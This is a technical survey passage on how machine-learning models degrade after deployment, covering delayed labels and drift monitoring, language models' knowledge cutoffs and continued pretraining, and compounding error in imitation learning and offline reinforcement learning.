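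Labels used as they arrive can give a biased measure of a model's accuracy. A bank can label a loan as a default in its third month but cannot label one as sound until the twelfth, so the early labels are all defaults. The bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Similarly, hospitals that perform biopsies only on patients a model flags will discover the model's false alarms but few of the cancers it missed.

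*What Changed?* (2026) measures how late labels affect a detector that monitors inputs and answers separately. With immediate labels, the detector took 1,300 cases to find concept drift. It took 2,300 when labels arrived 1,000 cases late and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late. The delay did not affect its detection of covariate shift. If the inputs also change, monitoring them can therefore give an early warning before the labels arrive, as *Concept Drift and Covariate Shift Detection Ensemble with Lagged Labels* (2020) proposes.

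When labels are expensive, a second model can help developers estimate the error rate from only a few. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses a second model to label most cases and people's labels to correct that model's bias. Suppose the second model finds errors in 10% of a large set of predictions. On a smaller random sample, it finds errors in 9% and people find them in 12%, so the corrected estimate is 10% + (12% − 9%) = 13%. The corrected estimate is right on average however poor the second model is, although a better model makes it more precise. Zhang and colleagues combine this correction with limits like Podkopaev and Ramdas's, so developers can check the result continually.

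In a test on images with increasing noise, each step supplied one image with a true label and 15 without. The model's average error crossed the permitted level at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, and a monitor that used only the true labels did so at about step 800, so the gain from the second model was modest. A monitor with no true labels raised no alarm during the test. The default settings allowed up to a 25% chance of a false alarm, which many developers would find too high.

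### What remains unsolved, especially for language models

For NIST's March 2026 report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with more than 200 participants from government, industry and research. They found wide agreement that developers should monitor AI systems after release, but few established methods for doing it. The report collects expert opinion and does not test any monitors, so it is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult but not of how often monitoring fails.

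Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories, from security to effects on society. Drift belongs mainly under "functionality", the question of whether a system still works as intended. The unsolved problems they list there include:

- detecting drift and declining performance;
- finding reliable right answers to compare outputs with, since labels after release are often late, expensive or unavailable;
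- deciding what counts as normal performance and how large a departure should trigger action;
- tracking performance over long periods;
- comparing alternative models systematically.

Participants also disagreed or were unsure about who should do the monitoring and how often. Every category shares several difficulties, including the lack of trusted standards, the cost, and the risk to users' privacy when someone reads the logs.

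The shortage of right answers is worse for language models. Unlike deciding whether an email is spam, summarising a contract has many acceptable answers and even more that are partly wrong. The same model may also give different answers to the same request, so a single bad answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. People can grade only a sample of the answers from a service that handles millions of requests. Developers therefore often use a second language model to grade answers, but workshop participants were unsure how to combine its grades with human ones.

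Zhang and colleagues tested their method with such judges by monitoring a small language model as it answered standard benchmark questions. From step 200, they introduced questions it could not answer correctly, and its average error crossed the permitted level at step 280. The alarm came at about step 509 on average with the weakest judge and about step 450 with the strongest, GPT-4.1. Better judges therefore help, but the test avoids the hardest part of the problem because the benchmarks have an answer key. When people disagree about the right answer, such as what makes a good summary, their grades cannot establish how biased the judge is.

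A judge can also share the monitored model's mistakes. If both learned from text that predates Messi's move to Inter Miami, the judge may accept "Paris Saint-Germain" as his current club. A fixed set of factual questions would avoid the need for a judge and reveal when a supplier has changed the model without notice. But the answer key also goes out of date, so someone has to update it.

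## How fast do language models go out of date, and does further training fix it?

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or nothing. Researchers measure how models go out of date after their cutoffs by asking them about events with known dates.

### Questions from the daily news

*Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) introduced Daily Oracle, a benchmark that grows every day. Language models write true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from six of the day's news articles, and a filter discards questions that people could have answered before the article appeared. The paper analyses a version with 31,510 questions about events from January 2020 to December 2024. One asks which state would report the second known human case of bird flu in the US by March 2024 (Texas).

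The models first answered without any articles. This tests what a model has retained from its training data for events before its cutoff, and how well it forecasts later ones. Averaged over eight models, accuracy on the true-or-false questions fell from 64.7% at the start of the period to 50.7% at the end, about the same as guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%, it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. Dai and colleagues report these as relative declines of 21.55% and 11.33%. The table shows four of the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, in percent.

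| Model | Stated cutoff | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4 | April 2023 | 70.6 | 70.6 | 66.8 | 56.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | March 2023 | 52.4 | 54.2 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | September 2021 | 50.3 | 50.4 | 44.4 | 41.5 | 43.1 |

GPT-4's accuracy fell ten points between 2022 and 2023, the year of its cutoff. But accuracy often began to fall well before the cutoff. Dai and colleagues suggest this happens because training data under-represents recent news. That is plausible, since people keep writing about an event for years.

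Part of the decline on true-or-false questions comes from refusals, which count as errors. Mixtral-8x7B scored 36% on these questions in 2024, far below chance, because it often declined to predict the future. Without Mixtral-8x7B and Mistral-7B, the average decline between 2020 and 2024 is 9.5 points instead of 11.9.

The later questions might also have been harder. *Daily Oracle* has no human scores to rule this out, but *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compares models with human forecasters on questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Human forecasters scored 0.232 on questions from before the models' cutoffs and 0.243 on later ones, so the two sets were about equally hard. The models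 scored 0.11 and 0.24, although they were supposed to simulate ignorance of the earlier outcomes. Their error jumped at each model's own cutoff, in September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and in January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The models forecast about as well as people did after the cutoff, and scored better before it because they had access to the answers.

### When the knowledge really ends

A stated cutoff is a poor guide to how current a model is on a particular subject. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) define a model's effective cutoff for a source such as Wikipedia as the date of the version that the model fits best. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so lower is better. A model that gives every actual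 next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The effective cutoff is the month with the lowest average perplexity.

Three models trained on the Pile, a public text collection that includes a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, had an effective cutoff of March 2020. The RedPajama models were trained on data that included a 2023 copy of Wikipedia, yet they fitted the 2019 versions best.

Cheng and colleagues found the reason by searching the training data. Over 80% of the Wikipedia pages in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023, because new web crawls pick up many old copies of pages. Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss copies that differ only in spacing or citation numbers. The Pile's makers had counted their copy of Wikipedia three times, which outweighed the older versions. Models trained on a version of the Pile without these repeats had an earlier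 effective cutoff. This is good evidence that the number of copies matters as well as the date of the newest one.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests models of 2026 on 200 multiple-choice questions about financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. It fits each model's monthly accuracy with a curve that starts flat, declines, and then flattens again. The first month at the lower level is the model's boundary.

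| Model | Released | Stated cutoff | Measured boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | February 2025 | February 2025 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | February 2026 | June 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September 2026 | March 2026 | March 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | April 2026 | June 2026 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October 2026 | June 2026 | June 2026 |

None of these boundaries is earlier than the model's stated cutoff, and two are later. This is compatible with Cheng and colleagues' result because a boundary marks the end of the decline in accuracy, while an effective cutoff marks the version a model fits best. Claude Haiku 5.5's accuracy began to fall in October 2025, eight months before its boundary, so its stated cutoff is correct but its knowledge of the preceding months is patchy. Some boundaries are also uncertain. When the researchers resampled the questions,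 Claude Haiku 4.5's boundary ranged from July 2024 to April 2025.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that a stated cutoff may refer only to the pretraining data. The user feedback that developers collect later reveals a little about newer events, so a model's knowledge can extend past that date. Asking the model for its cutoff is no more reliable than using the stated date. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that Grok 4's answers deteriorated at the cutoff its developer had declared, November 2024, but the model gave the date as November 2023.

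### Which tasks age

On some language tasks, models barely get worse over time. In *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks*, Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) further trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on labelled examples from the earliest period of each of four datasets. They tested it on every later period and compared it with versions trained on newer examples. The scores below are out of 100 and account for both missed cases and false alarms.

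| Task | Oldest version, first test period | Oldest version, last test period | Newest version, last test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding names in tweets | 67.5 | 77.8 | 80.0 |
| Recognising negative product reviews | 69.9 | 73.9 | 78.9 |
| Restoring capital letters in news text | 97.5 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Assigning news articles to sections | 84.2 | 78.2 | 86.6 |

The oldest version scored higher on later test data in two of the four tasks, but later data can be easier. Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017, and every version of the model scored about ten points higher on tweets from 2019 than on tweets from 2018. The last two columns avoid this problem by comparing two versions on the same data. In that comparison, the oldest version scores 1 to 8 points lower than the newer one on every task.

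Agarwal and Nenkova chose tasks in which the right answer does not depend on the date. For example, a scathing review from 2003 still counts as negative. Their results therefore concern changes in the inputs, and general pretraining seems to protect against those. The score of a network without pretraining fell from 21.8 to 10.1 at finding names. Some of RoBERTa's pretraining text came from the same years as the tests, an advantage that a deployed model lacks. But on product reviews, two older systems whose pretraining text ended before the last test period did not deteriorate either.

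The models of 2026 show the same division between remembering and reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly recalled 87% of the quarterly earnings that a group of large US companies published before the model's accuracy began to decline, and 31% of those published after its boundary. Li, Wan and colleagues also gave it each company's recent accounts and asked for a forecast. Its forecasts were worse for the later quarters, but so were those of an older model used as a control, and the two declines did not differ significantly. The later quarters were probably harder to predict in general.

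Professional knowledge may age slowly too. *ORQA* (2026) reports that 14 of 15 models did at least as well on questions whose source was newer than their cutoff as on the other questions. This is weak evidence, because the newest models had very few questions with newer sources (three for GPT-5.4).

Programming requires both reasoning and knowledge of libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions whose names and inputs can change between versions. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on 29 versions of the popular Python libraries PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on functions that had changed between versions than on functions that had stayed the same. The gap was widest for the newest versions.

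Newer training data might not close this gap. Cipollone and colleagues report that closeness to a model's cutoff does not explain the decline, and that specifying which version to use made no measurable difference. Most wrong answers were real functions from the right library. The training data mixes code for many versions, often without labels, so it can include the right answer without the model learning which version that answer belongs to. The newest functions have also had the least time to appear in published code, which may be why models do worst on them.

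### Looking up the answer

Developers can give a model newer text without changing the model itself. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. Cipollone and colleagues found that supplying the right documentation raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points.

Dai and colleagues tested retrieval on Daily Oracle by giving models the five most relevant articles from a news archive. Fresher articles generally helped, but accuracy still declined over the years. Old articles sometimes made Llama 3 8B less accurate than it was with no articles. The researchers excluded everything published on or after the day the answer became known, so the articles could inform a forecast but were not supposed to contain the answer. The results are therefore weaker evidence against retrieval than they would be if the articles could have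 included the answer.

When the researchers supplied the article from which they had generated the question, accuracy approached 90%. Most models still did worse on later articles, which Dai and colleagues attribute to outdated representations of language. Another possible explanation is that the models answered questions about older articles partly from memory.

The results for web search are similar. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) reports scores on multiple-choice questions about research published after each model's cutoff. Unrestricted search raised DeepSeek R1's score from 0.57 to 0.76 and a Claude Sonnet model's from 0.72 to 0.81. With search limited by date, the scores were 0.64 and 0.70, so most of the benefit of unrestricted search probably came from finding the published result.

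Retrieval can repair much of the damage when someone has written the answer down and the search finds it, but the model has to start a search first. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a coding model looks up documentation only when something indicates a gap in its knowledge. If a function has been superseded but still runs, nothing prompts the model to check.

### Training on newer text

In continued pretraining, developers train an existing language model further on newer text, still with the objective of predicting the next token. This takes much less compute than training a new model from scratch, but it can cause forgetting, the loss of earlier knowledge or skill.

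A model with a single adjustable number w shows why. Suppose its loss is (w − 1)² on old text and (w − 3)² on new text. Training on the old text sets w to 1. Further training on the new text alone moves w to 3, and the loss on the old text rises from 0 to 4. The remedy is replay, mixing old data into the new. If a share α of the further training data is new, w settles at 1 + 2α. With equal amounts of old and new text, w is 2 and the loss is 1 on each. A real model has billions of adjustable numbers and can fit far more old and new text at once, but the training loss penalizes forgetting old knowledge only if the data still contains that knowledge.

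The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the model during training. Large adjustments let a model learn new text quickly but disturb more of what it learned before. Developers usually lower the rate during training, so they have to decide how far to raise it again for each update.

Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, tested these choices on 114 monthly web crawls from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters at length on the first month, then updated them each month with a fixed amount of text. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, spaced about two years apart in the data. The table shows results for the larger models. Each figure is the average difference in perplexity from a single model trained on all the months together, so lower is better.

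| Method | Earlier months | Current month | Later months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New text only | +8.5% | −1.1% | +15.6% |
| New text only, lower peak learning rate each month | +6.0% | −0.2% | +16.0% |
| Half new, half replay | +0.7% | +0.7% | +16.3% |
| Half new, half replay, lower peak learning rate each month | −0.2% | +1.6% | +16.6% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +0.1% | +4.5% | +17.8% |
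| Retraining from scratch every two years | −0.3% | +3.8% | +17.7% |

Without replay, the models forgot a good deal of the older text. Lowering the peak learning rate from month to month reduced the forgetting a little, and replay almost eliminated it. Too much replay made the models learn new text more slowly. If every month gets an equal share, the current month makes up less than 1% of the data by the end.

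Combining half replay with a falling learning rate did as well as retraining when tested on earlier months, and better on the current month. It used 440 billion tokens, while the seven retrained models used 1.16 trillion in total, 2.6 times as many. But the comparison somewhat favours the updated models, because a model retrained every two years is often more than a year old. When Li, Armandpour and colleagues compared models of the same date trained on the same amount of text, a model trained from scratch was better than an updated one.

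The last column shows that no method helped much with text from later months. Perplexity on that text was about 16% to 18% higher with every method, so developers have to keep updating their models.

The best amount of replay depends on the subject. For maths questions from an online forum, going from no replay to equal shares of old and new data lowered perplexity on current material from 3% above the reference model to 2.5% below it. For PyTorch's documentation, the same change raised perplexity from the reference model's level to 13% above it. PyTorch dates from 2016, so crawls from before then contain nothing about it. Replay also hurt performance on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, but helped with NumPy, which dates from 1995.

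### What a small average gain conceals

In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) updated six open models with between 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They trained each model on educational web pages from crawls made after its cutoff, without deliberately adding old data, and tested it on Daily Oracle. Macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives each possible answer equal weight, rose by an average of 0.043 on questions from after the cutoff and 0.027 on questions from before it. Each model's average over 13 standard tests of general skills stayed within 0.01 of its original value.

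New facts explain at most part of these gains, because the models also improved on questions about events later than all the new training text. That improvement averaged 0.028, about the same as on the old questions. The extra gain on events that the new text could cover is therefore only about 0.015, roughly how much a score can vary between repeated training runs. On true-or-false questions from after the cutoff, Gemma 3 1B's macro-F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.60, but its accuracy rose only from 56% to 60%. A model could produce this pattern by no longer favouring one of the two answers, without learning much news, so some of the improvement may come from more balanced answering.

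Many individual answers also changed in ways the averages don't show. The next table gives the percentage of all true-or-false questions on which the answer changed from wrong to right, and the percentage on which it changed from right to wrong.

| Model | Before cutoff: wrong to right | Before cutoff: right to wrong | After cutoff: wrong to right | After cutoff: right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
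| OLMo 2 7B | 26.0 | 9.3 | 25.3 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.7 | 13.1 | 20.6 | 15.6 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 20.0 | 12.3 | 21.5 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 13.3 | 10.4 | 18.1 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.2 | 8.5 | 16.0 | 14.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 7.7 | 10.2 | 10.7 | 11.8 |

OLMo 2 1B, for example, gained 7.7 points on the older questions, but it also lost 12.3 points' worth of answers that used to be right. It had started with 55% correct, so the update spoiled more than a fifth of its correct answers. Over all the models and settings they tried, Öncel and colleagues estimate that each additional correct answer came with the loss of about 0.6 old ones. (Their figures are not fully consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy on the older questions rises by 7 points, not the 16.7 that the table implies.)

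Some of these losses come from guessing rather than forgetting. A model that guesses on a true-or-false question both before and after an update will go from right to wrong a quarter of the time. Llama 3.1 8B started with 74% correct, the score it would get if it knew 48% of the answers and guessed the rest. Random changes in those guesses could turn 13% of its answers from right to wrong, more than the 8.5% observed. The losses in the table are therefore an upper limit on forgetting. Users may not care about the distinction, because an update that improves the average can still break many answers they relied on.

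### Why the two studies disagree about forgetting

TiC-LM found substantial forgetting without replay, while Öncel and colleagues added no replay and found that performance on old questions improved on average. They attribute this to the overlap between web crawls. Only about 30% to 40% of the addresses in each of their crawls were new. The rest had been crawled before, and many of those pages presumably still had much of their old text. Training on a new crawl therefore includes some replay automatically. The old pages that make a model's effective cutoff earlier than its stated one also help it retain what it learned.

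Overlap cannot be the whole explanation, because TiC-LM's crawls overlap too. Li, Armandpour and colleagues removed duplicates only within each month, so a page could reappear in later months. But they updated their models 113 times over eleven years, while Öncel and colleagues' main experiment used a single update with pages from about 16 months. A crawl probably revisits many pages from the previous year and far fewer from a decade ago, so automatic replay should protect recent knowledge better than old knowledge. In a smaller test, Öncel and colleagues updated Llama 3.2 3B three times, each time with six months of text. Its score on questions from before the cutoff went from 0.536 to 0.535, which suggests that a few successive updates do little harm.

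The two studies also measured different things. Perplexity on an old crawl depends on everything in its pages, including layout and the topics popular at the time, which can change while the facts stay the same. When Li, Armandpour and colleagues measured how well their models predicted names in Wikipedia passages that had not changed, the models trained without replay were only 2.6% worse than the reference model on earlier months, compared with 8.5% on the crawls as a whole. Their performance on a given month of Wikipedia sometimes peaked years after they had trained on that month's crawl. A model can therefore get worse at predicting web pages from 2014 but retain most of the facts in them, as long as later pages repeat those facts.

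### Which new data to collect

Updating a model on recent text works reasonably well for facts that many pages repeat, but the evidence suggests that adding more text by filtering less strictly helps little, if at all. Öncel and colleagues compared 6 billion tokens of carefully filtered pages with 40 billion tokens from a less strict selection. Two of the three models they tested gained nothing from the larger set, and the third gained only a little.

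A newer crawl mostly adds more of what was already common, and it can have new gaps. Common Crawl, whose crawls both studies used, has stopped collecting articles from the *New York Times*. A growing share of the text it does collect was written by other language models, which causes separate problems.

Replay had opposite effects on maths and PyTorch, so no fixed recipe suits every subject. Li, Armandpour and colleagues suggest that future methods could adapt the amount of replay, but someone would still have to find out where the model is weak and look for text that would help. Neither study collected data that way. The researchers in both set their rules for selecting text without checking what the models got wrong, so their results show how much fresh data can help without exploration.

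## What goes wrong when a model trained on recorded behaviour starts to act?

A self-driving car's mistakes affect its next camera images, whereas a spam filter's mistakes have no effect on the next email. If the car drifts towards the kerb, its camera soon shows a view of the road that may be missing from recordings of careful drivers.

Behaviour cloning is the simplest way to train a model to act. Developers record an expert's observations and actions, then train a policy to predict the action from the observation, as a classifier predicts a label. When the policy takes over, its own actions change the mix of situations it encounters. This is covariate shift, because the right action in each situation stays the same.

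### How one mistake leads to others

Suppose a cloned driver has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step of a 100-step drive. If it can never get back on course, the chance that it is off course at step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ, and the expected number of steps off course is

(1 − 0.99) + (1 − 0.99²) + … + (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) ≈ 37

If it always recovers immediately, the expected number is only 100 × 0.01 = 1.

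| Steps in the drive | Off course, no recovery | Off course, immediate recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 200 | 114 | 2 |

If a driver never recovers from a mistake, doubling the length of a short drive almost quadruples the number of steps spent off course, because the driver has twice as many chances to make a mistake and stays off course twice as long, on average, after making one.

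Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a general bound of this kind. Let T be the number of steps, let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let ε be the policy's average error rate in the situations the expert reaches. The policy's total cost then exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε. A short argument shows why:

1. Write ε₁, ε₂, …, ε_T for the error rates at each step. Their average is ε, so they add up to Tε.
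2. Until its first mistake, the policy does exactly what the expert would do. The probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t.
3. After that mistake, the policy may do badly for the rest of the run. At most T steps remain, so the extra cost is at most T.
4. The expected extra cost is therefore at most T · (ε₁ + … + ε_T) = T · Tε = T²ε.

For the 100-step drive, the bound is 100 steps, well above the actual 37. But Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that in some problems the total error does grow with T². They cite a sequence-prediction task in which a mistake makes the later answers wrong until another mistake cancels it. With an error rate of 1%, their formula gives about 29 wrong answers in 100, so recovering by chance does not help much.

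Ross and colleagues also prove a bound that grows only with T: the extra cost is at most uTε. The error rate ε now refers to the situations the policy itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards.

To see this, suppose the expert first drives the whole route, then hands step 1 to the policy, then steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each handover changes one action, which adds nothing if the policy agrees with the expert at that step and at most u if it does not. The T handovers together therefore add at most uTε. u is small if the expert can correct any mistake within a step or two, but it can be as large as T if a mistake sends the car over a cliff, and the bound is then no better than before.

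### Asking the expert about the learner's situations

To achieve a low error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, developers need training data from those situations. Ross and colleagues' method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), collects it as follows:

1. Record the expert performing the task, and train a first policy on the recordings.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it reaches.
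3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, and train a new policy on everything.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the policy that does best in validation.

In one test, a linear controller learned to steer in a racing game from a person's demonstrations. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the person recorded more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of about 1,000 examples each, and never fell after 15.

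The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of what to do when standing right against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger collected examples of that situation. With its best version, Mario travelled an average of 3,030 units per stage, out of about 4,250.

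The benefit was smaller in handwriting recognition, where accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%. A mistake there changes only one part of the next input, the model's prediction of the previous letter.

The racing experiment is close to a fair test of whether a lack of exploration causes failures. DAgger did far better than cloning with the same task, expert, type of controller and amount of data. But DAgger explores only weakly, because it collects data wherever the policy goes and does not look for the most informative situations.

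### When copying the recordings is enough

The T² bound takes the per-step error rate ε as given. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) ask how ε depends on the demonstrations. Longer demonstrations contain more examples of the same policy, so they may lower ε.

They therefore consider the probability that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run. If the total reward for a run is between 0 and R, the learner's expected loss is at most R times this probability. For an expert that always takes the same action in the same situation, they prove that with n demonstrations the loss is at most

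8R · ln(2N/δ) / n

where N is the number of policies that training can choose from and δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. With a million policies, δ = 5% and R = 1, about 14,000 demonstrations limit the loss to 1%, whether a run lasts 10 steps or 1,000. If the learner can earn a reward at every step, R grows with T, so the loss grows with T but not with T².

This result depends on several conditions:

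- The policies that training can choose from include the expert's own.
- The policy uses the same parameters at every step, as most neural networks do, so a longer run does not give it more to learn.
- Training minimises the logarithmic loss, the standard loss for language models, which penalises a policy for giving the expert's action a low probability.
- The expert does not act at random. If it does, and every step can earn a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can still grow with T².

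Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, no method that queries the expert can improve on the bound for every set of policies. Interaction can still help on particular problems. They construct one in which the learner could identify the expert's policy at once by asking what to do in a situation the expert never visits. A learner that deliberately goes there needs only a few runs, while DAgger does no better than cloning.

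In their experiments, longer runs did not significantly increase the loss for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider. The loss did grow with length in a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences require a more complex policy. The imitators had the same architecture as the experts, which guarantees the first condition.

Real imitators often do not meet this condition, for example when a robot has fewer senses than the person demonstrating the task. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports experiments on learners with incomplete information, in runs of 50 to 450 steps. Cloning got much worse as the runs got longer, while DAgger declined less. The contrast with Foster and colleagues' results suggests that compounding error comes mainly from a mismatch between expert and learner rather than from too few demonstrations.

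### Imperfect experts and continuous actions

Interaction also helps when the expert makes random mistakes that the learner should not copy. If 5% of the expert's actions are wrong, only 0.6% of 100-step demonstrations and 0.004% of 200-step demonstrations contain no mistake. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the number of demonstrations needed to match the error-free expert grows exponentially with the length of the task. If the same imperfect expert can be asked what to do in situations the learner reaches, the number of rounds needed grows at most with the square of the length.

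Their work also applies to language models, because each word a model writes becomes part of its next input. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model provides what it would have written at each point, much as in DAgger. Sriraman and colleagues tested a version of this on school maths problems. It worked about as well as training the student to copy the teacher's answers when the teacher was reliable, and much better when the teacher was very noisy.

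Foster and colleagues' argument also depends on the learner matching the expert's actions exactly, which is possible for words or button presses but not for a steering angle. Small deviations can then lead to larger ones. If each step multiplied a deviation by 1.1, an error of one millimetre would grow to about 14 metres in 100 steps.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a learner's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where disturbances die out on their own. The proof uses two systems that look identical in the recordings. A learner that copies the expert closely enough to do well on the recordings will destabilise one of them. The result applies to every method that learns only from recordings of an expert and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

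The recordings do not show how the system responds off course, and this blindspot is the underlying problem. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that simple cloning works well if the expert's recordings are varied enough, and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) likewise recommends exploratory data. More complex policies, such as ones that commit to several actions at a time, can also help. But if the system itself is unstable, no method that relies on expert recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in error. These are worst cases, though, and the losses of Foster and colleagues' walking figure did not compound even though it also had continuous actions.

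### Guessing the value of untried actions

Behaviour cloning can at best match the expert. Offline reinforcement learning tries to do better by using the rewards in a fixed set of recordings. It usually estimates a value Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. A standard update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The maximum is over every action a′ available in s′, including actions that the recordings rarely or never show there. For those, the network has to guess.

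Choosing the action with the highest estimated value favours overestimates. Suppose the recordings show that one action is worth 10. Nine other actions never appear in the recordings. Each is really worth 5, but its estimate is equally likely to be 6 too high or 6 too low, independently of the others. The probability that at least one of the nine is estimated at 11 is 1 − (½)⁹, or 99.8%, so the agent will almost certainly choose an action worth 5 over one worth 10. The update also carries the false value of 11 into the estimates for earlier situations.

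An agent that can act would try an overrated action, receive less reward than it estimated and lower the estimate. It would correct underestimates by exploring. An agent that learns only from recordings cannot try actions, so it cannot correct either kind of error this way.

Cautious methods reduce the damage by keeping the agent close to the recorded actions or by lowering the values of unfamiliar ones. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method from 2020, adds a penalty to the training loss:

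α · [ln Σ e^Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

The first term sums over all actions, so it is close to the highest value of any action in that situation. The penalty is therefore large when an action other than the recorded one has the highest value, and α sets the penalty's weight.

Caution also suppresses good actions. Suppose the penalty lowers the estimated value of every untried action by 8. The overrated action falls from 11 to 3, so the agent rightly avoids it. But an untried action that is really worth 15, and that the network has estimated correctly, falls to 7, so the agent chooses the familiar action worth 10 instead. The agent cannot determine from the recordings which of the two high estimates is right.

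Another approach is to learn a model of the environment from the recordings and let the agent practise in it, but the model's errors can also compound. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025), errors exploded in 12 or 16 of 18 set-ups, depending on the measure, unless the networks used layer normalisation, which keeps their internal signals on a stable scale. The method avoids an explicit penalty but still depends on detecting unfamiliar situations, using a threshold on the model's uncertainty that roughly marks where the recorded data end.

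### Two learners with the same experience

In a 1963 experiment by Held and Hein, one kitten moved around while an apparatus moved a second kitten in the same way. Both received the same visual input, but only the active kitten developed normal vision. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built a version of this for Atari games, extending a 2019 experiment by Fujimoto and colleagues. An active agent played a game and learned from the results. A passive agent with the same architecture learned from the same data in the same order, but never influenced what the active agent did. The two agents otherwise differed only in their starting weights.

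Across 57 games, the passive agent generally did far worse than the active agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in over 75% of situations on average. Their value estimates were similar for the actions the active agent usually took and differed more for the others.

Ostrovski and colleagues then changed one part of the set-up at a time:

- **Copied targets.** They trained the passive agent towards the values calculated by the active agent's network. This removed the overestimates, but in all except the easiest games the passive agent still failed to learn well. Passing false values back therefore makes the problem worse but is not its main cause.
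- **More random actions.** The gap narrowed when the active agent acted at random more often, because the data then covered more of the alternatives.
- **More training.** Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse.
- **Fewer passive layers.** When the passive agent shared all but the last layer of the active agent's network, it played equally well.

In another test, they copied a trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on data from the original's play. The copy began as a good player, but its performance soon collapsed in all except the easiest games. This happened even when the copy only had to predict the rewards that followed each action. Its predictions became accurate for common actions but drifted for rare ones, and some drifted high enough to change which actions it chose.

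Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the passive agent's performance gap to the combination of narrow data and a network that extrapolates freely from it. The gap shrank substantially when only 10–20% of the agent's training data came from its own play, and it disappeared at 50%.

This comparison supports Jiang and colleagues' diagnosis more strongly than a drop in accuracy after deployment would, because it rules out differences in the architecture and in the age and amount of the data. But it covers only one family of learning methods, and the agents learned from only the most recent million steps. Ostrovski and colleagues contrast their results with earlier successes in offline learning from all 200 million steps of an agent's training. Enlarging the passive agent's store of data mostly slowed its decline but did not stop it.

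### Reasons that the recordings leave out

Recordings can mislead even when they contain every action many times. They show what happened after an expert chose an action, but the expert's reasons may be missing from the data.

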